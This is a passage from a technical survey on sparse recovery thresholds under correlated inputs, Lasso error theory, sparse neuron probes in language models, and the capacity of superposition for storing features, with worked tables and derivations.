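Blocks of two inputs show where the sign effect comes from. Suppose both inputs are active and have correlation r. Both belong to A, and the average of ξᵀΣ⁻¹ξ is 2, so the block contributes

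2 + a²sᵀΣ⁻¹s,

where sᵀΣ⁻¹s equals 2/(1 + r) if the signs are equal and 2/(1 − r) if they are opposite. (Huang's formula for this special case appears to have 1 + r and 1 − r exchanged. The version here follows from his general theorem and agrees with his numerical results.)

A block in which one input is active contributes

1 + a² + h(aq) + h(a/q),

with q = √((1 − r)/(1 + r)) and h(t) = (1 + t²)Φ(−t) − tφ(t). Replacing r with −r exchanges q and 1/q and leaves the sum unchanged. A block with no active input also contributes the same amount for r and −r. The sign effect therefore comes entirely from blocks in which both inputs are active, though the other blocks affect the total and the best value of a.

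Consider again 16,384 unknowns, of which 1,095 are nonzero at random positions. Independent inputs require 4,096 measurements. Evaluating the formula for 8,192 correlated pairs gives approximately:

| Nonzero entries and correlation | Strength 0.5 | Strength 0.9 | Strength 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced signs, either correlation | 4,100 | 4,330 | 6,000 |
| All positive, positive correlation | 4,030 | 3,900 | 3,790 |
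| All positive, negative correlation | 4,180 | 4,690 | 6,880 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the recovery threshold shifts by at most 2%. At 0.99 with balanced signs, the requirement rises by almost half, although only about 37 pairs have two active members and about half of those have opposite signs.

Such a small number of correlated pairs can matter because they allow the norm to fall with little change to the measurements. If two active inputs have weights of 2 and −2, changing these to 1 and −1 lowers the l1 norm by 2. It changes each measurement by x₁ − x₂, which has variance 2(1 − r), or 0.02 at r = 0.99. Other weights can offset such a small change while adding less than 2 to the norm, so a wrong solution can have a smaller norm than β. If the weights are 2 and 2, the same reduction changes each measurement by x₁ + x₂, which has variance 3.98, and offsetting that adds much more to the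 norm.

The effect of block length follows from the same term. In a block of L active inputs with equal signs and correlation r^d at distance d,

sᵀΣ⁻¹s = (L − (L − 2)r)/(1 + r).

Per input, this is 1 when the inputs are independent. When r = 0.9, it is 0.53 for L = 2 and 0.10 for L = 20. When r = −0.9, it is 10 for L = 2 and 18.1 for L = 20, and it never exceeds 19, however large L is.

### The transformed descent cone

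The geometric argument for independent inputs also covers correlated ones. After the change of variables u = Σ^½β, the null space of X is uniformly random again and the descent cone C of the l1 norm at β becomes Σ^½C. Bellec notes that the theorem in *Living on the edge* then places the threshold at

n = D(Σ^½C),

where D is the statistical dimension. This holds for any invertible Σ at any size, up to a margin of order √p, and doesn't require Huang's limits. His formula can be read as a way to compute D.

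When Σ is too complicated for that, one can bound the change in D instead. Amelunxen, Lotz and Walvin (2017), in *Effective Condition Number Bounds for Convex Regularization*, studied how far an invertible linear map can change the statistical dimension of a cone. For the map Σ^½, let R be the largest eigenvalue of Σ divided by the smallest. Their results give

D(C)/R ≤ D(Σ^½C) ≤ R·D(C), and D(Σ^½C) ≤ D(C)/R + (1 − 1/R)p.

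The second upper bound never exceeds p, however large R is.

These bounds are valid but very loose. For pairs with a correlation of 0.5, R is 3, so the bounds place the threshold between 1,365 and 12,288 measurements. In the table, it lies between 4,030 and 4,180. In the ring with r = 0.5, the smallest eigenvalue is zero when p is even, so the bounds don't constrain the threshold at all, even though it moves by only 1%.

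Their main result replaces R with the squared condition number of a random projection of the map, averaged over projections onto slightly more than D(C) dimensions. A random projection mixes the directions that Σ^½ shrinks with those it stretches, so a few tiny eigenvalues have little effect. The improvement is largest for very sparse problems. With p = 16,384, pairs at a correlation of 0.9 and D(C) = 100, the bound based on R is 1,900, while their formulas for random projections give an estimate of about 280. With D(C) = 4,096, these formulas give no useful estimate.

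The eigenvalues can be very misleading when all inputs share a factor. Suppose every pair of inputs has the same correlation r > 0. For p = 16,384 and r = 0.5, R is about 16,000. Each measurement then contains a common component multiplied by the sum of the entries of β, so in a large problem, any vector that fits the measurements must have almost the same sum as β. If the nonzero entries of β are all positive, this sum is also its l1 norm. A vector with the same sum has a larger l1 norm if any of its entries is negative, so basis pursuit behaves as if it were restricted to nonnegative vectors. The number of measurements required for 1,095 nonzero entries falls from 4,096 to about 3,330, the value on the curve for nonnegative vectors. With balanced signs, knowing the sum adds only one equation, and the threshold stays at about 4,096.

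### The error of the Lasso under correlation

Huang left open whether the threshold without noise is also the point where the Lasso's sensitivity to noise becomes unbounded, as it is for independent inputs. Celentano, Montanari and Wei (2020) had already developed the theory that answers this question in *The Lasso with general Gaussian designs with applications to hypothesis testing*.

They compare the Lasso on n random measurements with a simpler problem in which someone observes all p entries of Σ^½β, each with independent Gaussian noise of variance τ². In the simpler problem, the Lasso minimizes

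(ζ/2)‖y′ − Σ^½b‖² + λ‖b‖₁,

where y′ holds the noisy observations and b is the candidate vector. Two equations determine τ and ζ:

τ² = σ² + E‖Σ^½(b̂ − β)‖²/n,

ζ = 1 − E[number of nonzero entries of b̂]/n,

where b̂ is the solution of the simpler problem. The first adds the error in all the weights to the original noise. The second accounts for the Lasso's ability to fit noise with the inputs it selects. Celentano and colleagues proved that the equations have exactly one solution if σ > 0 and Σ is invertible. For well-conditioned Σ and sufficiently sparse β, they also proved that the original Lasso solution has almost the same distribution of errors as b̂.

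When the nonzero entries are far above the noise and λ has its best value, the equation for τ² takes the same form as for independent inputs:

τ² = σ²/(1 − D(Σ^½C)/n).

When n is close to the threshold, a small shift in the threshold therefore has a large effect on the error. With 4,500 measurements and the 1,095 nonzero entries of the table, τ² is about 11σ² for independent inputs and 26σ² for pairs with a correlation of 0.9 and balanced signs. If all the nonzero entries are positive, τ² is about 7.5σ² at a correlation of 0.9, but at −0.9, 4,500 measurements are below the Lasso's threshold.

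Celentano and colleagues estimate τ from the data, without knowing Σ or β, by dividing the root mean square of the residuals by 1 − m/n, where m is the number of inputs the Lasso selected. One can compute this estimate for several values of λ and keep the λ that makes it smallest, which also minimizes the estimated prediction error. As the previous section showed, that λ tends to be too small for selecting the right inputs.

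The same theory allows tests of individual weights. The debiased Lasso adds a correction to the Lasso solution to remove the shrinkage:

β̂ + Σ⁻¹Xᵀ(y − Xβ̂)/(n(1 − m/n)).

Here the rows of X have covariance Σ. Earlier versions omitted the factor 1 − m/n, which is harmless only when m is much smaller than n. In an example with 25 measurements, 100 unknowns and 20 nonzero entries, Celentano and colleagues found that omitting the factor distorted the distribution of the estimates, while including it made them close to normal and centered on the true weights. Their confidence intervals have the right coverage on average over all inputs, but guaranteeing coverage for one chosen input requires a separate leave-one-out method. Both methods need Σ, which a researcher working on a probing problem would have to estimate from unlabeled tokens, though this is easier than finding more labels.

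Bellec gives a shorter proof that the two thresholds coincide. If basis pursuit fails for a vector β because another vector has the same measurements and a smaller norm, scaling both vectors up keeps their measurements equal but widens the gap between their norms. The Lasso's error can therefore grow without bound among vectors with the same signs as β. Above the threshold, Bellec uses a restricted eigenvalue condition on the descent cone. The usual argument for the Lasso requires λ to exceed the correlation between the noise and every input. Bellec avoids this requirement by adding a multiple of the sign vector s to the error, so that the sum lies in the cone even when λ is small.

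Even above the threshold, the Lasso solution does not converge to β as n, p and k grow in proportion, because the total squared error approaches a positive value.

### Exact recovery with a failed irrepresentable condition

In the French example, neuron 3 has an irrepresentable value of 1.2, and the Lasso selects it whenever it selects neurons 1 and 2. Huang's formula shows how much the same neuron hinders recovery when there is no noise.

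Let j be an irrelevant input that correlates only with active inputs. Call m its irrepresentable value, now with its sign, and ω the part of its variance that the active inputs do not explain. Working out the minimization for this block shows that input j adds

h((1 − m)a/√ω) + h((1 + m)a/√ω)

to the required number of measurements. At a = 1.29, the value for the 4,096-neuron example, an uncorrelated irrelevant input adds 0.08. Neuron 3, with m = 1.2 and ω = 0.28, adds 1.02, about as much as learning one more unknown coefficient. If the label is x₁ − x₂, then m = 0 and neuron 3 adds almost nothing.

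Each such triple of neurons in an otherwise independent problem therefore raises the threshold by about one measurement, so a hundred would raise it from 4,096 to roughly 4,190. With noisy measurements, the same hundred triples would cause the Lasso to make a hundred false selections, and collecting more data would not remove them.

The two results are compatible because basis pursuit requires an exact fit, so neuron 3 can enter the solution only if other inputs cancel the error it introduces. The Lasso allows that error at every positive λ, and λ cannot shrink to zero when the data are noisy.

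### Feature activities that are never negative

If feature activities are never negative, all nonzero entries in a decoding problem have the same sign. The correlation between two inputs corresponds to the cosine between two feature directions. Decoding should therefore be easier, by Huang's result, when features that are active together have similar directions, and harder when they have opposed directions.

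Applying this to a neural network is an inference. Huang's theorem does not cover a decoder that rules out negative activities, and it assumes Gaussian rows with supports placed independently of Σ. The calculation for pairs can be adapted by requiring v to be nonnegative outside the support and by changing how often the two members of a pair are active together. For 1,095 active features out of 16,384, it gives approximately:

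| Cosine within each pair | Activity within each pair | Neurons required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 3,330 |
| −0.9 | Independent | 3,850 |
| −0.9 | Never together | 3,260 |
| 0.9 | Independent | 3,240 |
| 0.9 | Always together | 2,430 |

Nearly opposite directions hurt recovery only if their features are sometimes active together. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, opposite directions tended to go to features that never occurred together. If large networks do the same, this arrangement would lower the recovery threshold for typical activations.

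Noise shrinks the advantage for similar directions. When two directions have a cosine of 0.9, the measurements determine the sum of their activities well, but the difference has 19 times the noise variance of the sum. A decoder could then detect that the pair is active but fail to determine how the activity divides between the two features.

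## Sparse probes on neurons, from 2016

Researchers began fitting probes to neural networks without thinking of the task as sparse recovery. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) studied how successive layers change an image on its way to a classification. They left the network unchanged, fitted a separate linear classifier, or probe, to the activations at each depth, and compared the errors. In ResNet-50, a vision network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probes' error fell almost steadily, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% near the output.

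The class becomes easier to predict from a weighted sum of activations in deeper layers, though these layers can't contain more information about the photograph, because each layer computes its output from the one before. This can happen even without training. When Alain and Bengio probed a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

### From layers to neurons

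In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues ranked neurons by the absolute size of their weights in a linear probe. They ran sentences through recurrent networks for translation and next-word prediction, and fitted a logistic regression to predict each word's part of speech from the neurons' activations. They used the elastic net because the l1 penalty alone tends to keep only one of several highly correlated neurons. Some of the highly ranked neurons were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to the names of months and another that responded to negation.

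To check the ranking, they kept only the neurons at its top or bottom and measured the probe's accuracy, with and without refitting its weights. For English parts of speech in a translation network, where the full probe reached 93.5%, the results were:

| Neurons kept | Original weights | Refitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |
| Top 20% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
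| Bottom 20% | 21.5% | 87.2% |

The bottom 20% of neurons, ranked by their weights in the full probe, look useless with those weights but do nearly as well as the top 20% after refitting. Their original weights were small because other neurons already carried much of the same information, so a low rank is poor evidence that a neuron is uninformative.

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, applied the method to BERT and three other language models to count how many neurons a probe needs. They added neurons in order of rank, refitting the probe each time, until its accuracy was within half a point of a probe on all the neurons. BERT has 9,984 neurons, and 400 were enough for parts of speech, while a harder grammatical task required 1,500. These counts depend on the ranking, so smaller sets may exist. They also depend on the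 choice of axes, because they treat every entry of a layer's output as a neuron, including entries that a rotation could mix without changing what the network computes.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

The accuracies in the table look less impressive beside the 91.6% achieved by guessing each word's most frequent tag without using the network. A probe can approach this figure by recognizing words from their activations and memorizing a tag for each. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map "walk" to "verb" without using any information about the word's role in the sentence.

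Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test of how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears in the text. The network cannot have learned these labels, so any success on them comes from the probe. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective on part-of-speech tagging than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

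Even linear probes can memorize a lot. The selectivity figures of Durrani and colleagues imply that their full probe on BERT got about 82% of the random labels right. With 400 neurons, this fell to 64%, while accuracy on the real task hardly changed.

A probe that uses only a few neurons can memorize much less than one that uses them all. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible yes-or-no labelings of 1,000 activation vectors. A probe with a weight for each of 16,384 neurons can typically produce all of these labelings, while a probe that uses only 8 of the neurons can produce at most about 2¹⁶² of them, counting every choice of neurons and weights.

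In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues agreed that probes need controls but objected to the design of control tasks. In a control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, so the best possible model only memorizes, and the task looks nothing like natural language.

Later work has adapted the controls to other shortcuts. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and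 0.26 for a Qwen model in area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

A probe can have high selectivity even when it reads a concept that is only correlated with its target. For example, a probe for politicians that reads a neuron for people in general can do well when the negative examples are random tokens. The same neuron helps little in predicting random word labels, so the probe's selectivity is also high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property, which goes too far when concepts are correlated.

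### A good classifier with a bad ranking

The usual way to evaluate a ranking was to fit a probe on the top k neurons and report its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that this accuracy depends as much on the probe as on the ranking. They compared three rankings:

- the weights of a linear probe, following Dalvi and colleagues
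- a greedy search with a classifier that assumes Gaussian activations
- the difference between a neuron's average values under different labels, which needs no probe

They then paired each ranking with both the linear and the Gaussian classifier, and added reversed and random rankings for comparison. The tests covered two multilingual models, nine languages, 13 grammatical attributes and three layers, for a total of 156 cases per model. In about half of the cases, one classifier did better with random or reversed rankings than the other did with its own best ranking. The Gaussian classifier often did better because it memorized words, as its lower selectivity showed. With few neurons, the linear classifier did better on the Gaussian ranking than on its own.

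Antverg and Belinkov also changed the values of highly ranked neurons and measured the effect on the model's predictions. The mean-difference ranking, which did not excel in the probing tests, was the best at finding neurons that the model used.

The French example shows how correlation makes such rankings disagree. The label was x₁ + x₂, and the general neuron had a correlation of 0.6 with each of the two specific neurons. If the label instead records only whether x₁ + x₂ is positive, the differences between class means are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 1.2, so the general neuron ranks first. A linear probe with enough data gives it a weight near zero and ranks it last. The first ranking correctly identifies which neuron differs most between the classes, and the second correctly identifies which neurons add information to the others, but neither shows which neurons the network uses.

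### The k-sparse probe

By 2023, then, there was a case for probes with very few neurons and for choosing those neurons separately from the final classifier. Gurnee and colleagues did both. Let yᵢ be 1 if token i has the feature and −1 if not, and let xᵢ be the neuron values for that token. A k-sparse probe with a squared penalty solves

minimize Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, xᵢ·β + b) + (1/2γ)‖β‖², with at most k nonzero entries in β,

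where ℓ is a classification loss, b a constant, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The neurons came from the hidden layers of the models' feed-forward blocks. In the largest model, each of these layers has 16,384 neurons, which gives about 10²⁹ possible sets of eight.

Most of the selection methods score every neuron and keep the top k. The score can be the difference between the class means, the mutual information between the neuron and the label (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other), or the size of the neuron's weight in an l1-penalized logistic regression. Adaptive thresholding starts with many neurons and repeatedly drops those with the smallest weights, refitting after each round. Refitting allows a neuron's weight to grow when a correlated neuron is dropped.

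Optimal sparse probing does best-subset selection with cutting planes. Fitting the weights for one set of k neurons is an easy convex problem, and its solution also gives a lower bound on the loss of every other set. This bound is linear in variables that equal 1 for the neurons in a set and 0 for the rest. The algorithm solves an integer program to find the set with the lowest loss that the bounds so far allow, fits the weights for that set, adds the resulting bound, and repeats. When the bounds rule out any loss below the lowest one found, the set with that loss is provably optimal.

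Gurnee and colleagues tested more than 100 features in ten collections, from programming languages and parts of speech to the occupations of famous people. They used seven language models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same text, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's flagged tokens that have the feature) and recall (the share of tokens with the feature that the probe flags). The table gives averages over models and features on unseen data, using the best layer for each feature.

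| Selection method | F1 at k = 1 | F1 at k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32 |
| l1 logistic regression | 0.818 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53 |

The serious methods differ by at most two points in F1, and a probe on eight random neurons reaches 0.755. Because so many sets of neurons predict almost equally well, F1 is weak evidence of which set is right.

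The optimal method did worse than the l1 penalty at k = 8 partly because it searched far fewer neurons. To save time, Gurnee and colleagues first filtered the neurons by mean difference, keeping 1,024 for the other methods and only 50 for this one. They also stopped the search after 60 seconds, which often cut it short for larger k, and convergence often required a strong squared penalty.

When neurons are correlated, the filter can discard a neuron that the best probe uses. Suppose neuron A equals f + g, where f is the feature of interest and g is an unrelated feature that interferes with it, and neuron B equals g. Then A − B recovers f exactly. But if f and g are independent, B has the same average whether or not f is present, so the filter will probably discard it. The probe then can't use B, even if it is later proved optimal for the neurons that remain.

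### Compound words and context neurons

Language models often have to combine several tokens into one concept. "Social security" is two tokens and means something different from either word alone. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect each of 21 such compounds. For each compound, they collected 2,000 short texts that ended in it, 4,000 that shared only its first word, and 4,000 that shared only its second.

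In early layers, Gurnee and colleagues found many individual neurons that separated these texts almost perfectly, but on ordinary text the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. They picked out three neurons in one layer that each responded to "social security" and to many other things. The sum of the three activations was almost always higher for "social security" than for any other phrase they observed, because the neurons' other triggers rarely coincided. They believed this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model.

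In Pythia-1B, the best individual neurons detected compounds better than the best random linear combinations of neurons did. If the features had no special relation to the neurons, the two should have performed about equally well.

Some neurons in the middle layers seemed to respond to a single context, such as French text or Go code. One neuron in Pythia-1B was active on the word "return" only in Go, although many programming languages use the word. These neurons were identified from activations averaged over each passage, then checked token by token to make sure that a "French" neuron was not just a neuron for French nouns.

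They also ablated these neurons by fixing their values at zero on every token, and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. In the 70M model, removing one French neuron raised the average loss on French text by 8%, with little effect on other languages. In the 6.9B model, the increase was only 0.2%. From the smaller model to the larger, the effect shrank by a factor of 40, while the number of neurons grew by a factor of 43. One neuron per model is too few to establish a trend, but the larger model clearly depends much less on any single French neuron. The result can't show whether a neuron has a minor role or many substitutes.

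Across all seven models, larger models tended to need fewer neurons per feature, though the number changed little for parts of speech and compound words. Scale can also increase the number. Where a small model has one neuron for capital letters, a larger one may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouted text, so a probe for capital letters needs more neurons.

### What correlation does to these findings

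If two neurons carry nearly the same information, the sparsest probe keeps one and drops the other. To list all the important neurons, Gurnee and colleagues suggest repeatedly removing the selected ones and refitting the probe. This finds the dropped neurons, but it also finds neurons that merely correlate with the concept, which would include the bottom 20% in Dalvi and colleagues' table.

The result is also ambiguous when one neuron predicts a feature poorly but three together predict it well. The three may represent the feature in superposition, as with "social security". They may also represent narrower features whose union is the target. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for particular sports, which a probe for athletes can add up. Or the target may be a composition of features. A probe for living female soccer players could combine one neuron each for living people, women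 and soccer.

Checking which neurons fire together identifies the union, because a soccer player activates the soccer neuron and usually none of the others. Telling superposition from composition requires looking at what else activates each neuron, since all three neurons fire in both cases. In a composition, the other triggers share a recognizable property, such as being about women, while in superposition they are unrelated phrases. The boundary is partly a matter of judgment. The sport neurons responded to almost any text about their sport, except for the ice hockey neuron, which seemed to be a neuron for Canada.

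The choice of negative examples matters as much as the choice of method. As the earlier example of politicians showed, it determines which of several correlated concepts a probe finds. Even when the negatives are a fair sample of the text, a probe can fail to reveal that a neuron also responds to other, rare concepts. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but more than half of its activations were on other text, mostly section titles.

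Suppose 1 token in 1,000 belongs to a paper title, 1 in 800 belongs to a section title, and a neuron fires on exactly these two groups. Its precision as a detector of paper titles is 99.6% in a data set with three random negatives for every paper-title token, but only 44% in running text. Adding more random negatives would improve the estimate slowly. Adding section titles to the negatives would expose the problem immediately, but only if the researcher thought to include them.

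### Optimal neurons that the network may not use

A proof of optimality covers one data set, one loss and one list of candidate neurons. Even then, sampling noise can cause the wrong set of neurons to fit best. Suppose the label equals neuron 1 plus noise with the same variance as neuron 1, and neuron 2 has a correlation of 0.99 with neuron 1. With 200 independent tokens, neuron 2 fits the label better than neuron 1 about one time in six. More tokens fix this problem, since an exact search does not need the irrepresentable condition to find the right neurons.

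A probe cannot show which neurons a network uses, however much data it is trained on, because it is fitted to activations and labels without the weights that connect those neurons to later layers. Suppose two networks have identical activations in the probed layer, but later layers use only neuron 1 in one network and only neuron 2 in the other. Every probe gives identical results for both networks, and the unused neuron can even predict the label better.

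Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that indicated a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive. Removing these neurons one at a time hardly affected the model's answers to questions about the same facts. The model may have computed the fact earlier, so that the neurons only responded to it, or other neurons may have compensated for the missing one.

Dalvi and colleagues had already seen that a neuron's probe ranking may not match its importance to the network. They also ranked neurons by how closely each matched some neuron in a separately trained translation network. Removing the top 50 neurons in this ranking lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, a standard scale from 0 to 100. Removing neurons in the order given by a part-of-speech probe did less damage.

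### Neuron communities

Recent research starts with neurons' effects on the output and then looks for a concept. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) cite several results that suggest small groups of neurons perform identifiable computations. Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found sparse sets of neurons that implement rules of thumb for arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that perform addition, including in questions about months and weekdays. Arora and colleagues (2026) reported that, for subject–verb agreement, circuits of neurons can be as sparse and faithful as circuits of SAE features.

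Shilov and colleagues searched for such groups without choosing the tasks in advance. They ran 10 million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text through Llama-3.1-8B. For each prompt, they scored every neuron j by

|hⱼ · ∂ log P/∂hⱼ|,

where hⱼ is the neuron's activation at the last token and P is the probability of the model's top prediction. The score estimates how much the neuron affects that prediction. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and connected neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict. A standard algorithm then divided this graph into communities, at six levels of detail.

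The causal tests used new prompts and measured how far an ablation shifts the model's next-token probabilities, as a KL divergence (zero means no change). A community explains a prompt, within a given set of layers, if it passes three tests:

- Removing the community's neurons shifts the prediction by at least 0.7.
- Removing all feed-forward neurons in those layers, apart from a few that score among the top five in their layer on more than 20% of prompts, also shifts it by at least 0.7.
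- Keeping the community and those few common neurons while removing the rest shifts it by at most 0.2.

Communities of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of prompts, at least four layers on 8.7%, and at least twelve on 3.3%. The explanation is always partial, because attention and all the other layers keep working. The tests also cover only the last token, so they miss mechanisms spread over several positions.

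The 10.3% figure needs a baseline because a prompt counts as explained if any community passes in any tested set of layers. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons among communities within each layer. The shuffled communities explained 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones.

When Shilov and colleagues ranked neurons in the same experiment by the strength of their activations and ignored the gradient, coverage fell to between 2.5% and 2.7%, slightly below the shuffled baseline. Strong activity was therefore a poor guide to which neurons drive a prediction. This is a reason for caution about probes, which also lack information about a neuron's effect on the output. However, probes use labels, which this comparison did not test.

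One community of six neurons, one in each of six layers, makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing these six neurons shifted the prediction by a median of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four common neurons, out of the 86,016 in the six layers, shifted it by 0.053.

Shilov and colleagues then tried every subset of the six, keeping the common neurons in those layers and still removing the rest. The most effective neuron, in layer 14, restored most of the prediction by itself, lowering the average shift from 4.56 to 0.68. But removing that neuron from the full group left the shift at 0.06 to 0.07, about where it was before. The other five could replace it, and a pair of them was nearly enough.

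Ablating only the layer-14 neuron would therefore have made it seem to do nothing. Similar redundancy could explain why removing single neurons for facts about people had so little effect, but nobody has shown this. Not every community is redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the average shift from 0.05 to 7.37.

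## How many active features one activation can reveal, from 2022

The neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for "social security" also responded to unrelated phrases, as they would if the layer stored more features than it has neurons. A probe for one concept can work by adding up the activations of a few such neurons. Decoding means recovering all the features behind an activation, which becomes harder as more of them are active at once. The thresholds for basis pursuit apply to a powerful decoder and random feature directions. In a neural network, however, each neuron in the next layer computes only one weighted sum and applies one nonlinear function to it, and training determines the directions.

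### Directions that depend on co-occurrence

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues have both of these properties. They compress p feature activities into h = Df and try to rebuild them as

f̂ = ReLU(DᵀDf + b).

The toy network reads each feature along its own direction, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero. Elhage and colleagues describe this as compressed sensing with a weaker decoder. A layer with too few neurons for any compressed sensing method to work also has too few for this network, so n must be at least of order k log(p/k). When each feature is active on a fixed share q of inputs, k is about qp and this minimum is proportional to p. The number of features can then grow only in proportion to the number of neurons, but the ratio can be large. With q = 0.0001 and the unknown constant set to one, the bound allows about 1,100 features per neuron.

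The earlier example of one neuron, with two features in directions +1 and −1, shows why co-occurrence affects the directions. The arrangement works perfectly for features that never occur together, but if the two were always active together at equal strength, they would cancel and the neuron's activation would be zero.

Storing such a pair along a shared direction gives less error than storing only one of the features. Suppose the two strengths are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 whenever the pair is active. If a neuron stores only feature 1, the average squared error is 1/3, all of it from feature 2. If it stores the sum, and each feature is estimated as half of that sum, the total error falls to 1/12. The scaled sum (f₁ + f₂)/√2 is the pair's first principal component, the direction in which the pair varies most. When the toy networks lacked room for both members of a correlated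 pair, they represented this component and dropped the difference.

Elhage and colleagues observed the change with six features, grouped into three pairs. The two features in each pair were always active together. When the features were rare, their directions formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became more common, each pair gradually merged, until the network did the same as principal component analysis.

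In another experiment, a network with three dimensions stored six features in two groups of three, and the features in each group were always active or inactive together. Training tended to arrange the six features as the corners of an octahedron, with the features in each group perpendicular to each other and each one opposite a feature from the other group. When only one group is active, its features can be read without interference, even though the layer stores twice as many features as it has dimensions. A larger network showed roughly the same pattern. Elhage and colleagues found that features that were never active together instead tended to share a small subspace when the network had to use superposition.

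Elhage and colleagues were much less confident that these geometric results would carry over to real networks than that superposition would. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, used more realistic data, training networks to compress lists of which words occur in passages of internet text. They conclude that treating interference only as noise for the network to minimize and filter out is incomplete. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, gives an example of the alternative, in which "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions, so that each strengthens the reading of the other in texts that contain both. Prieto and colleagues found such arrangements more often in networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The arrangements produced clusters of related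 words and circular patterns, both of which researchers had already seen in language models.

These findings strengthen the earlier doubt about recovery theorems that draw the directions at random, independently of which features are active.

### Linear representation and linear accessibility

Elhage and colleagues wrote that linear representations make features "linearly accessible". Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, showed that these are two different properties. A layer represents features linearly if h = Df. It makes them linearly accessible if every feature j also has a probe vector uⱼ for which

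|⟨uⱼ, h⟩ − fⱼ| < t

on all inputs considered, where t is a tolerance. Garg and colleagues require this for every f with at most k nonzero entries between −1 and 1.

Since h is a sum of directions, the reading ⟨uⱼ, h⟩ is the sum of all the active fᵢ, each multiplied by ⟨uⱼ, dᵢ⟩. A good probe vector therefore has an inner product near 1 with its own feature's direction and near 0 with all the others. The directions may still be similar to each other. For example, if d₁ and d₂ have cosine 0.9, the probe vector (d₁ − 0.9d₂)/0.19 gives f₁ exactly, whatever the value of f₂, but the noise in this reading has 5.3 times the variance it would have along d₁.

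Garg and colleagues proved that all the directions can be similar at once. A slightly simplified version of their construction starts with nearly perpendicular vectors cⱼ of length one and adds two neurons:

dⱼ = (cⱼ, 3, 0), uⱼ = (cⱼ, 0, 3).

The inner product of uⱼ with dᵢ is still ⟨cⱼ, cᵢ⟩, so the readings are as accurate as before. Any two directions now have a cosine of about 0.9, as do any two probe vectors, but each probe vector has a cosine of 0.1 with its own feature's direction. This is possible because the vectors are long. If all directions and probe vectors have length close to 1 and the tolerance is small, each probe vector must nearly coincide with its feature's direction, and the directions of different features must be nearly perpendicular.

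The distinction also applies to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE's decoder columns correspond to directions and its encoder rows to probe vectors. Garg and colleagues point out that neither set has to be the "true" one.

### A nearly quadratic requirement

With basis pursuit as the decoder, a number of neurons of order k log(p/k) is enough. For linear decoding, Garg and colleagues proved that order k² log p is enough and that at least order

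(k²/log k)·log(p/k)

is necessary. An exponential number of features can still fit into a layer, but doubling the number active at once requires almost four times as many neurons.

The proof of sufficiency uses each feature's direction as its own probe vector. If the cosines between different directions are all below t/k, then k active features disturb any reading by less than t. For directions with random entries ±1/√n, the probability that a given pair's cosine exceeds μ is at most 2exp(−nμ²/2). Summing this bound over all pairs shows that suitable directions exist once n exceeds 4k² ln(p)/t².

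To prove the lower bound, Garg and colleagues study the p × p table of inner products between probe vectors and directions. Showing that some directions must be similar would not be enough, because similar directions can be harmless. The table has rank at most n and diagonal entries near 1. A theorem Noga Alon published in 2003 implies that if n is too small, at least one off-diagonal entry exceeds t/k in absolute value. One such pair of features does little damage on its own, so they apply the theorem to every group of p/(4k + 1) features. Each group must then contain an interfering pair.

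Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, implies that if every large group of features contains an interfering pair, there are so many such pairs that some probe vector responds by more than t/k to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign. Activating these k features together pushes the reading past t even though the probe's own feature is absent, which contradicts the requirement.

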